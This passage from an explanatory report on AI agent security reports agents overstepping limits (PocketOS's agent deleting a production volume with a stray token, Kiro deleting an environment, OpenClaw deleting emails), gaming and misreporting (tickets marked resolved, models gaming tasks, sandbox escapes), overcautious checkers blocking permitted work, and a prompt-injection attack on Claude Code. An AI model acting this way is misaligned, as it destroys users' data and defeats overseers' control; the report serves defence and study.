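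The two results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, differ in the same way. Its Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check, and Anthropic made it the default in August 2026. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then built an attack specifically for Claude Code, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

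Both results can be correct. By a common statistical rule, no successes in 720 independent runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent runs, and the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was different. According to Heaton, it never told the model to do anything harmful, but relied on the steps the agent would choose when a user asked it to summarise a web page. More training against planted instructions might not have helped, because a model can't refuse an instruction that the attacker hasn't written.

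### Whether injection can become rare enough

In the NCSC post, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that companies can contain prompt injection but may never eliminate it. He says training and marking can only imitate the separation between commands and data that databases have, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

The practical advice is to assume the model will follow planted instructions and to use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. A company should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and if it couldn't tolerate the remaining risk, it should consider not using a language model for the job. David C also worries that companies are now adding language models to most of their software much as they once added databases to websites. SQL injection attacks on websites peaked around 2010, when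 many sites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

AI developers are more hopeful about training. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" but said it was aiming for agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from it. That goal doesn't require perfect security. Businesses already accept some card fraud and phishing because the losses are smaller than the benefits, and they could treat rare injections the same way. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models and the small number of known thefts both support this hope.

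Much of the disagreement is about whether an average failure rate is meaningful when an attacker chooses the input. A model that fails on one email in 500 is very reliable if the emails arrive at random, but an attacker will look for the one that works and send it to every company that uses the same product. Rehberger's result favours the NCSC's position, because a system with a measured failure rate of zero failed most of the time against someone who had studied it. That was a small test of one product, but a single working attack is enough to cause a loss.

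How much protection an agent needs also depends on what it can do. Suppose outsiders send a company 500 planted instructions in a year, and its agent obeys 0.21% of them, the rate in OpenAI's automated test. About one attack a year would succeed on average. If the agent only sorts support requests, somebody can fix the error by moving the misfiled request. If it can redirect a $200,000 supplier payment, one success may cost more than the agent saves. Training may already be good enough for the sorting agent, but the payment agent still needs a limit on changes to bank details that holds even when the model obeys the attacker.

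Neither side recommends relying on one defence. David C lists marking data among the useful ways to make attacks harder, and OpenAI tested Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark with safeguards switched on. Dehghantanha, whose survey holds that no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs, considers several layers of defence mandatory. Better models could also make containment less of a hindrance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will reduce task completion by less as models get better at planning and writing code, because its planning model must write a correct program before seeing any of the data.

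## When an agent exceeds its instructions without an attacker

An agent can change the wrong record even when it ignores every planted instruction. In one version of the invoice example, the agent changed bank details when the analyst had asked only for corrected postal addresses. In most documented cases of this kind, the agent was partway through an ordinary job when it took a step nobody had asked for, though news reports often call such agents "rogue".

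### How a small request grows

Most requests leave something out, and the model fills the gap with a guess. Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, an August 2026 collection of stories from people who work with AI in accounting, includes an example from Byron Patrick, a product manager at Karbon, which makes software for accounting firms. After a conversation with a customer, Patrick asked an assistant to help pull together some thoughts. A summary would have been enough, but the assistant also created a shared document and drafted a Slack message to the team. This caused no harm, and Patrick now has the agent set out a plan before it acts.

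Guesses are riskier when the agent meets an obstacle. After a tool call fails, the model can report the problem and stop, or generate another call that gets around it. Training that rewards finished tasks probably makes workarounds more common.

An agent can get around a failed login by using a different credential. If it can read a folder, it can also read any key left there, which is an example of what Goel calls ambient authority. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group, warns in *Claude didn’t go rogue. Permissions did* that such an agent can gather the rights of every credential it can see, however carefully the company has limited the agent's own account. Agents can do the same with information. Avani Desai, who runs the accounting firm Schellman, told Accounting Today that an agent on trial there had wider access than it needed and began using material unrelated to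 its task.

Agents can also lose a restriction partway through a job. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on an email inbox. It started deleting emails without asking, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from a British accountancy body, Yue had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but the real inbox was so big that the agent lost the instruction. Compaction, which shortens the agent's history, could easily cause that if it omits an early message. A small test inbox might never fill the context, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

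Repeating the instruction doesn't always help. Kacee Johnson, co-founder of the AI Native Accounting Foundation, found that Anthropic's Claude Cowork kept replacing Johnson's edits to a file with its own earlier version. Johnson told it to ask first and saved that as a permanent instruction in the settings, but it could still overwrite the edits in a new session. Johnson now saves the edited file under a different name or in another place.

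Adding instructions can also make an agent perform worse. Jason Bradley of Caseware, which makes audit software, gave an agent extra written guidance and tested it on eight levels of accounting questions. Its scores rose on five levels but fell from 86% to 76% on the simplest. Bradley measured accuracy, not overreach, but a long list of prohibitions also takes up room in the agent's context and might have similar side effects.

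Sometimes an agent meets a target without doing the work the target is meant to measure. Johnson has seen technology companies whose AI support agents marked tickets "resolved" without fixing the problem or checking with the customer. This is harder to notice than a deletion because the figure a manager would look at improves. The company finds out when the customer comes back, usually angrier.

An agent can also notice something real and act on it without asking. Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, built an agent named Arthur to keep a fictional company's books on a spreadsheet. When two invoices arrived from the same vendor on the same day for the same amount, Arthur deleted one as a duplicate. Harris thought it was reasonable to suspect a duplicate but not to delete it. Later, with access to Harris's inbox, Arthur emailed a vendor to reschedule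 a delivery because it had concluded that Harris would be out. Harris then retired the agent.

Ellen Choi, who runs the consultancy Edgefield Group, had a similar case. Her assistant, TARS, was monitoring sales of the firm's courses when one customer made several purchases that looked like duplicate payments. TARS recommended refunding thousands of dollars, but the purchases were legitimate. TARS had read-only access, so it couldn't issue the refund itself, and Choi turned the recommendation down. A payment record alone often can't show whether a customer paid twice by mistake or bought two of something. Somebody has to ask the customer, which takes a short email, whereas a wrong refund or a deleted invoice can take hours to sort out.

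People volunteered these anecdotes, and several of them work for companies that sell accounting software or advice on AI. The anecdotes show how agents overreach in ordinary office work, but they can't show how often this happens.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented case in a small business began on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach customers.

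The agent found that a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company didn't know it could also delete a database.

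The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, its interface for software, to delete the volume. The API checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume and appeared to be deleted too. Crane says it took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule in its instructions against destructive commands unless the user asks for them. As quoted, the rule covers commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and the request to Railway wasn't a git command. Most programmers would see that a ban on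 overwriting code without permission also rules out deleting a database. According to Crane, the project also had its own safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destroying production systems.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild their reservations from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

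The data was recovered, as Crane announced on 27 April after hearing from Railway's chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The harm therefore seems to have been a weekend of disruption and manual work rather than the permanent loss Crane feared in the first post.

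Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". The narrower tokens he lists limit access to one workspace, project or environment. A staging-only token would have helped, but none of the tokens he lists can be restricted to managing domains, which was all PocketOS wanted its token for.

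Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could undo a deletion, but its API did not. Railway extended the delay to the API within a week (Railway, 2026), so customers would now have time to undo the same request, whether it came from an agent or a faulty script.

Another Railway customer reported a similar deletion in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a support-forum post under the name johanstivenrengifo. The customer says they asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and the agent reportedly deleted the database and created an empty one. This is a single unverified complaint, but deleting and replacing the database resembles a shortcut taken at Amazon a few months before the PocketOS deletion.

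### Kiro at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to explore their AWS costs.

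Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require. One senior employee called this disruption and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees linked the earlier one to another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer.

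Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company blamed a misconfigured role, meaning an overly broad set of permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action.

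The two accounts differ in tone, but both include permissions that were too broad and an interruption to a cost-tracking service. The newspaper also reported that Kiro chose to delete the environment, which would make this a case of overreach. That detail comes from unnamed sources, and Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address it.

Amazon's statements also seem to conflict over the earlier incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances". It had also said that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. All three statements can be true if the incident was internal.

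In March Amazon disputed another Financial Times report, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause was a user's error, which its systems had allowed to spread further than it should have. Corey Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, takes the first rebuttal as a sign that the company had moved from informing people to "coping". Amazon has a commercial interest in the question because it sells Kiro to other companies. After the December incident it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so a second person must again review a proposed change before it reaches a live service, whether a person or an AI agent proposed it.

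### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a security incident without touching the systems involved. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, says an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent also posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

The agent's answer was wrong, and an employee followed it. For nearly two hours, unauthorized employees could access systems containing sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

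*AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), calls the incident an operational failure, which fits the facts much better than the AI rebellion some coverage described. The agent published a forum post without being asked, which is normally harmless. The damage came when a person with the authority to change the systems trusted the post. If the engineer had read the answer before the agent posted it, the mistake might have gone no further, although the engineer could have missed it too.

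### Whether these are permission errors

After PocketOS, many security specialists argued that the model was irrelevant. The Identity Defined Security Alliance writes that an intern with too much access, or a tired developer pasting a command at 2 a.m., could have caused the same loss. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs the password-management company Keeper Security, calls the deletion an access control failure. Amazon made much the same argument about Kiro when it blamed "user error, not AI error."

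They are right that better permissions would have prevented the worst outcomes. A token that could manage only domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion whatever the model generated. A company can also replace a token today, but it can't retrain the model. Still, an accident that one change would have prevented can have other causes. The PocketOS deletion also wouldn't have happened if the agent had reported the mismatch and stopped.

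An ordinary script that encountered the wrong credential in staging would have failed with an error message. It wouldn't have searched other files for a token unless a programmer had written that step. A script with Kiro's permissions could have deleted the environment, but only if somebody had told it to. Amazon is therefore right that any tool could misuse the role, but an agent can delete the environment when its user has asked only for a repair.

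A person is a closer comparison. People do delete production databases, and some would use a token they weren't supposed to have. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows why they are running a command and that production matters more than staging, and will usually stop and ask for help after a mistake. An agent tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to repair the damage. A person would also have needed more than nine seconds to find the token and work out the request, which would have given them more chances to notice the danger. Someone using Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the API, where Railway hadn't yet added that protection.

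It is much harder to say whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. A fair comparison would have to count errors per task, because a company may give agents far more tasks than any employee could do.

The permission argument is weakest when the agent needs the permission for its job.

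| Case | Step nobody asked for | Would narrower access have stopped it? | What a script would probably have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Used a stray token to delete a volume | Yes, the task needed neither | Failed with an error |
| Kiro | Deleted an environment, according to the Financial Times | Yes, and so might a second approval | Made only the changes someone had written |
| Meta | Posted an answer on a forum | Yes, if it could only draft posts | Returned the analysis to the engineer |
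| Arthur at Sage | Deleted a suspected duplicate | Yes, but a bookkeeper sometimes has to delete entries | Applied a fixed rule, rightly or wrongly |
| Yue's inbox | Deleted emails without confirmation | Yes, but then it couldn't tidy the inbox alone | Asked every time, if programmed to |

A permission system can check whether Arthur may delete an invoice, but not whether these two invoices are duplicates. At Meta, the employee who followed the advice had the authority to make the change, so the systems accepted it. ITPro attributes that incident to human error, which is also fair, because the employee didn't check the advice well enough before acting on it. Permissions, human error and the model's behaviour can all help explain the same accident. Permissions mostly determine how much damage an agent can do, while the model's behaviour affects how often it does something that needs stopping.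 The company that runs the agent has far more control over the permissions than over the model's behaviour.

### How often models overreach

In November 2026, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment with gaps in it, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, the version on general release, so the result is probably a reasonable guide to Fable 5.2 as well. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement, but both articles rely on Anthropic's own testing.

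The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement in the behaviour that did the damage at PocketOS, where the agent used a credential from outside its task. Each scenario was built to give the model an opening to do this, and most office tasks don't have one, so the 3.1% rate doesn't apply to all of an office agent's tasks. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month and one in 100 has a stray credential within reach and a reason to use it. The company would see about three cases a month at the 3.1% rate, compared with 39 at the earlier rate. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and the share would be higher at a company that leaves keys in its configuration files.

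Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to write that it might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model is more careful in those cases, the 3.1% may understate the rate in real use.

The other measurements count different things.

| Model | Setting | What counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | 3.1% of scenarios | Pogorelec |
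| Claude Mythos 5 | Weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | 39% of scenarios | Pogorelec |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer, with instructions not to cheat | Gaming the task | 3.8% | *Section 4a* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with instructions not to cheat | Gaming the task | 31.6% | *Section 4a* |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise with internet access | Going beyond the exercise | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | Anthropic |
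| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Monitored use | Unwanted actions | Under 0.01% of completions | Anthropic |

*Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, reports how often models gamed a task by satisfying the test without properly doing the work. The support agents that closed unresolved tickets did much the same. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, gamed the task in almost a third of cases, although its instructions told it not to. The tests did not directly cover deleting databases, but they show that a written prohibition could not be relied on to stop that model.

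The hacking exercises are much further from office work. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. An agent told to break into systems, with its safeguards removed, will go too far more often than one doing office work.

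In four other incidents, Claude models treated live systems as part of a test environment, as PocketOS's agent had. An outside firm had built exercises in which the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million isn't a useful rate, though, because most of the transcripts gave the model no chance to do such a thing. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four incidents.

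The figure from Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 is probably the closest of these to everyday use. Unwanted actions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored, and they were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a goal of the model's own. The rate per task could be much higher. If a completion is one response from the model and a long task takes 200 of them, up to about 2% of such tasks would be affected, assuming the actions were spread evenly. Many of those actions may have been trivial, but the figure also includes only actions that the monitor detected.

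These rates don't measure whether one agent's shortcut can spread to the agents it works with. It might, because an agent can see a teammate's work in its context and follow it as an example, even if no one planted an instruction. If one support agent closed tickets early and the others could read its notes, they might start doing the same, and a manager who had tested each agent separately would have no warning. A company could check for this by testing the agents together on a set of tickets that includes some closed too early.

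## Limits that hold whatever the agent decides

The analyst could add a sentence to the invoice agent's prompt telling it never to change bank details. The model would read that sentence along with the invoices and the rest of its context, and would usually follow it. Alternatively, the company could give the agent a credential that permits changes only to postal addresses. The model could still request a change to a bank account, but the purchasing system would refuse it, whether the request resulted from a planted instruction, a colleague's message or a bad guess.

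### Rules in prompts and missing permissions

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a paper on enforcing policies for AI systems, calls rules in prompts "Pretty Please" requests. Prompts can guide a model, but they are the wrong tool for a rule that ordinary software could enforce.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 with requests that would break a company's policies, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. The agent carried out forbidden actions in more than 98% of these tests when it hadn't seen the policies. With the policies in its prompt, it did so in 13% to 15%, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

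A rule in a prompt helps less when the agent lacks the facts to apply it. A rule against sharing documents with outsiders, for example, does little if the agent can't tell who is an outsider. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the researchers withheld details about the particular people and files involved, and adding general company rules to the prompt cut violations from 95.3% of risky cases to 40.7%.

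*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares a one-page file of rules with a gate, software that refuses a fixed list of requests before they reach a service. In 90 runs with the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, twice with the rules file present, and the gate blocked them each time. In 45 runs with neither the gate nor the rules, such requests reached the service seven times. Because of a scripting error, no run used the rules file without the gate, so the tests didn't measure how much the file prevents by itself.

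A gate works only for rules that software can check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes that gates help when the system's records show whether an action is forbidden and the tool would otherwise allow it. A gate can enforce a ban on changing bank accounts, but it couldn't have corrected Arthur's guess about the duplicate invoice.

Clear instructions are still worth writing because they prevent many accidental errors. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 tasks each, with requests that left the permitted scope unclear. In 91 of the 384 runs, the agent changed something it shouldn't have. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent could change, this happened in none of the 384 repeat runs. However, nobody was trying to mislead the agents, and the added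 sentences were complete and correct. A busy analyst might write instructions that are incomplete or wrong.

### Credentials for one task and one environment

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. It is safer to start from a list of the operations the task requires than to take the usual shortcut of starting from the access a person already has. The invoice agent needs to read incoming invoices, read suppliers' names and postal addresses, and change a postal address.

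A task-scoped credential is a token that lists the operations an agent may perform and expires after a short time, such as an hour. When a run starts, the harness requests a token from a separate service, which issues one only if the task is approved. The system the agent is using, such as a purchasing system, checks the token on every request. If the service also stops issuing tokens when the project ends, a forgotten agent loses access once its current token expires.

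Many systems don't offer permissions this narrow. In that case, the company can put a small program, called a gateway, in front of the purchasing system. The gateway holds the full key, which the agent never sees, and accepts only the three operations. It has to run under an account that the agent can't use. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) found that safeguards running inside the agent were a recurring weakness in credential incidents, because text that takes over the agent can also disable them.

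Companies seem to know that they give agents too much access. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by the identity company Aembit (Hillary Baron, 2026), 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, although most of them agreed only "somewhat". Only 20% said they replaced agents' credentials continuously or after each use, and 33% didn't know how often they did. The available tools are part of the reason. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to other services, that found 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens.

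Testing and production need separate credentials, and the agent's test environment must not contain the production one. Writing "staging" in the prompt doesn't keep the agent out of production if a production key is in a nearby file, as it was at PocketOS. Before relying on a credential with limited permissions, someone should search the agent's environment for other credentials.

### Limits on connections, volume and spending

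To restrict outgoing connections, the company runs the agent in a sandbox with only one route to the network. A filter on that route blocks any destination that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without a network limit, a deceived agent could send out any secret it can read. The sandbox has to restrict files as well, because otherwise the agent could change its surroundings to get around the network limit.

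Anthropic also warns that any permitted connection can leak data the agent can read. If the permitted connections include a public code-sharing site, the agent can publish the supplier list there. Like the Codex sandbox, Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not its connectors to other services, unless the user runs all of Claude Code in a container.

A cap on volume needs a counter that the agent can't reset. The invoice agent's gateway could count address changes, refuse the twenty-first in a day and alert the owner. Spending limits should cover totals as well as single transfers. With a limit of $500 per transfer and no daily limit, an agent could send $50,000 in 100 transfers.

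Spending on the model needs its own cap. If each run costs $2, a limit of five runs a day keeps spending to $10 a day, even if strangers call the webhook a thousand times. But those calls could use up the limit before the scheduled nightly run, so the company should reserve one of the five runs for it.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a system that receives a valid delete request hides the data and erases it only after a set period. Abdelwahab reports that Railway, which waits 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume, now delays deleting backups too. Replit, a platform for building software with AI, keeps some deleted databases for seven days, according to Palmer (2025).

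The delay before deleted data is permanently erased has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. With a 48-hour delay, data deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday is gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before a Monday-to-Friday office reopens. Seven days would cover the weekend. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the trash. These measures don't help if an agent overwrites a record instead of deleting it, so the system should also keep earlier versions.

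A backup is safe from the agent if the agent can't reach any credential that can delete it. The backup software can copy the live data into a separate account that the agent has no login for. If the agent deletes the live data, the company still loses whatever changed since the last copy, which is up to a day's work with nightly backups. Someone should also practise restoring the data, since a backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete.

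### The invoice agent, redesigned

The company could rebuild the agent's access like this.

| Part | Original set-up | New set-up | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The analyst's own grant | Read-only account for the invoice mailbox | Mailbox provider |
| Supplier records | Permanent key | One-hour token to read names and addresses and change addresses | Gateway |
| Testing | No separate credential | Invented suppliers and a separate credential | Test system |
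| Connections | Any | Mailbox, gateway, model provider and internal summary page, with no outside images on the page | Network filter and the page's settings |
| Volume | No cap | 20 address changes and five runs a day | Gateway and the software that starts runs |
| Old addresses | Overwritten | Kept for 90 days | Gateway |
| Bank details | Agent edits them | Agent adds the invoice's account number to a queue | Gateway, which offers no way to edit them |

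Ordinary software compares each account number in the queue with the supplier's record and discards those that match. A person checks the rest by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The agent can no longer change a supplier's bank account by itself, even if someone forgets to retire it or an outsider plants an instruction. Removing its access to existing bank details also brings it closer to meeting Meta's Rule of Two.

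The agent can still enter up to 20 wrong addresses a day, but a wrong address does much less harm than a redirected payment, and staff can restore the old one. The cap should rarely delay the work, since it allows 1,200 changes over the 60-day migration.

### When to require approval

Some actions have to stay possible but deserve a person's attention. A simple rule is to ask for approval when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the cost of the mistake, and c is the cost of the review.

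Suppose a review takes five minutes from someone who costs the company $60 an hour, so each review costs $5. The agent should ask for a review before an action with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, because the expected cost is $50. A review isn't worthwhile when the possible loss is only $20, since the same chance gives an expected cost of 2 cents. Making an action reversible can also remove the need for a review. For example, if delayed deletion reduces the $50,000 loss to $200 of restoration work, the expected cost falls to 20 cents.

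The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only a share r of them, the benefit is p × L × r. In the $50,000 case, the reviewer has to catch more than 10% of mistakes to justify the $5.

The company usually doesn't know p, the chance that an action is wrong. If a review costs $5 and a wrong action would lose $50,000, the review is worth its cost when that chance is above one in 10,000. To be reasonably confident that an agent's error rate is below that, the company would need to see about 30,000 actions without an error. Even then, past results are a poor guide to how the agent will act once an attacker has found wording that works. When the probability is a guess, it is safer to base the decision to review on the size of the loss and whether anyone can reverse it.

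Expected cost is also a poor guide to losses the company couldn't survive. A one-in-a-million chance of a $3 million loss has an expected cost of $3, so under the rule nobody would review the action. But the loss would bankrupt a firm with $1 million in reserve. An agent shouldn't be able to take such an action alone.

Small errors cause trouble when they share a cause. Suppose an agent updates 5,000 records, and a mistake in each would cost $20. If there is a 0.1% chance that the agent has misread the instructions and will get every record wrong, the expected loss is 2 cents per record, or $100 for the batch. Asking a person about each record isn't worth the time, but one person should check a sample before the batch runs.

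### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% a few months earlier. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than requests to run commands, although they may reject many plans simply because they want something done differently.

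An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they were in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for automated review, which it sells as part of Claude Code.

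If reviewers were this inattentive about the $50,000 action, a $5 review would save $8.50 on average at the start of the day but only $2.50 by the afternoon, less than the review costs.

People did better in a shorter test with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, including those about harmless actions.

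Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, yet blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They could have chosen "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. A company that writes "ask a person" into every policy may get the same result.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a prompt may show only a short command that runs a script, not what the script will delete.

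Asking for approval less often can therefore improve oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model in which each request tires the reviewer, who then approves a dangerous action buried among hundreds of routine ones. The result depends on the model's assumptions about fatigue, but Anthropic's late-session figure is consistent with it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests reviewing whole plans and flagging irreversible actions. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may flood reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Ordinary software should therefore write the approval message from the actual tool call, showing the supplier's name, the old account number and the new one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that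 the prompt also show whether the user can undo the action. Ganesan proposes sending high-risk requests to the approver's phone, where each approval would cover one exact action and work only once. The design is not yet a working product.

### Automated review

A second model can also reduce fatigue by reviewing the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as reading files skip the review. For the rest, a quick check flags actions that look risky, and a slower check reconsiders them. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in a person.

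How well this works depends heavily on the test.

| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Share of bad actions caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | 13.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 89% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode, earlier version | 52 real cases of overreach | 83% | Anthropic |
| People outside the software industry | Seven overreaching actions in a simulated day | About 60% | Yan |
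| Claude Code's checker | 24 actions beyond an unclear request | 46% | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Code's checker | The same 24, with the scope written down | 92% | Yang and colleagues |

Yang and colleagues also tested the checkers in two other coding agents. The checkers caught only 7% of the out-of-scope actions in OpenAI's Codex and 20% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. The benchmark's instructions are deliberately ambiguous. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the correct answer is to delete only the user's own. A checker can't enforce a restriction nobody has stated. When the scope was written down, Codex's checker caught 74% to 80% of the out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code's caught 80%.

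Even then, Codex's checker sometimes recognised that the user hadn't authorised an action and approved it anyway because the likely damage seemed limited. Claude Code's checker was inconsistent, missing between 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions when the researchers repeated the test. Using a language model as a checker can reduce bad actions, but it can't guarantee that an action is blocked, as withholding the permission needed for it would.

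Wrongly blocked actions matter too, because they push people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. Claude Code's checker blocked 37% of permitted actions in the ambiguous tasks, but only 2% when the request stated the scope. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

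### The joint guidance of May 2026

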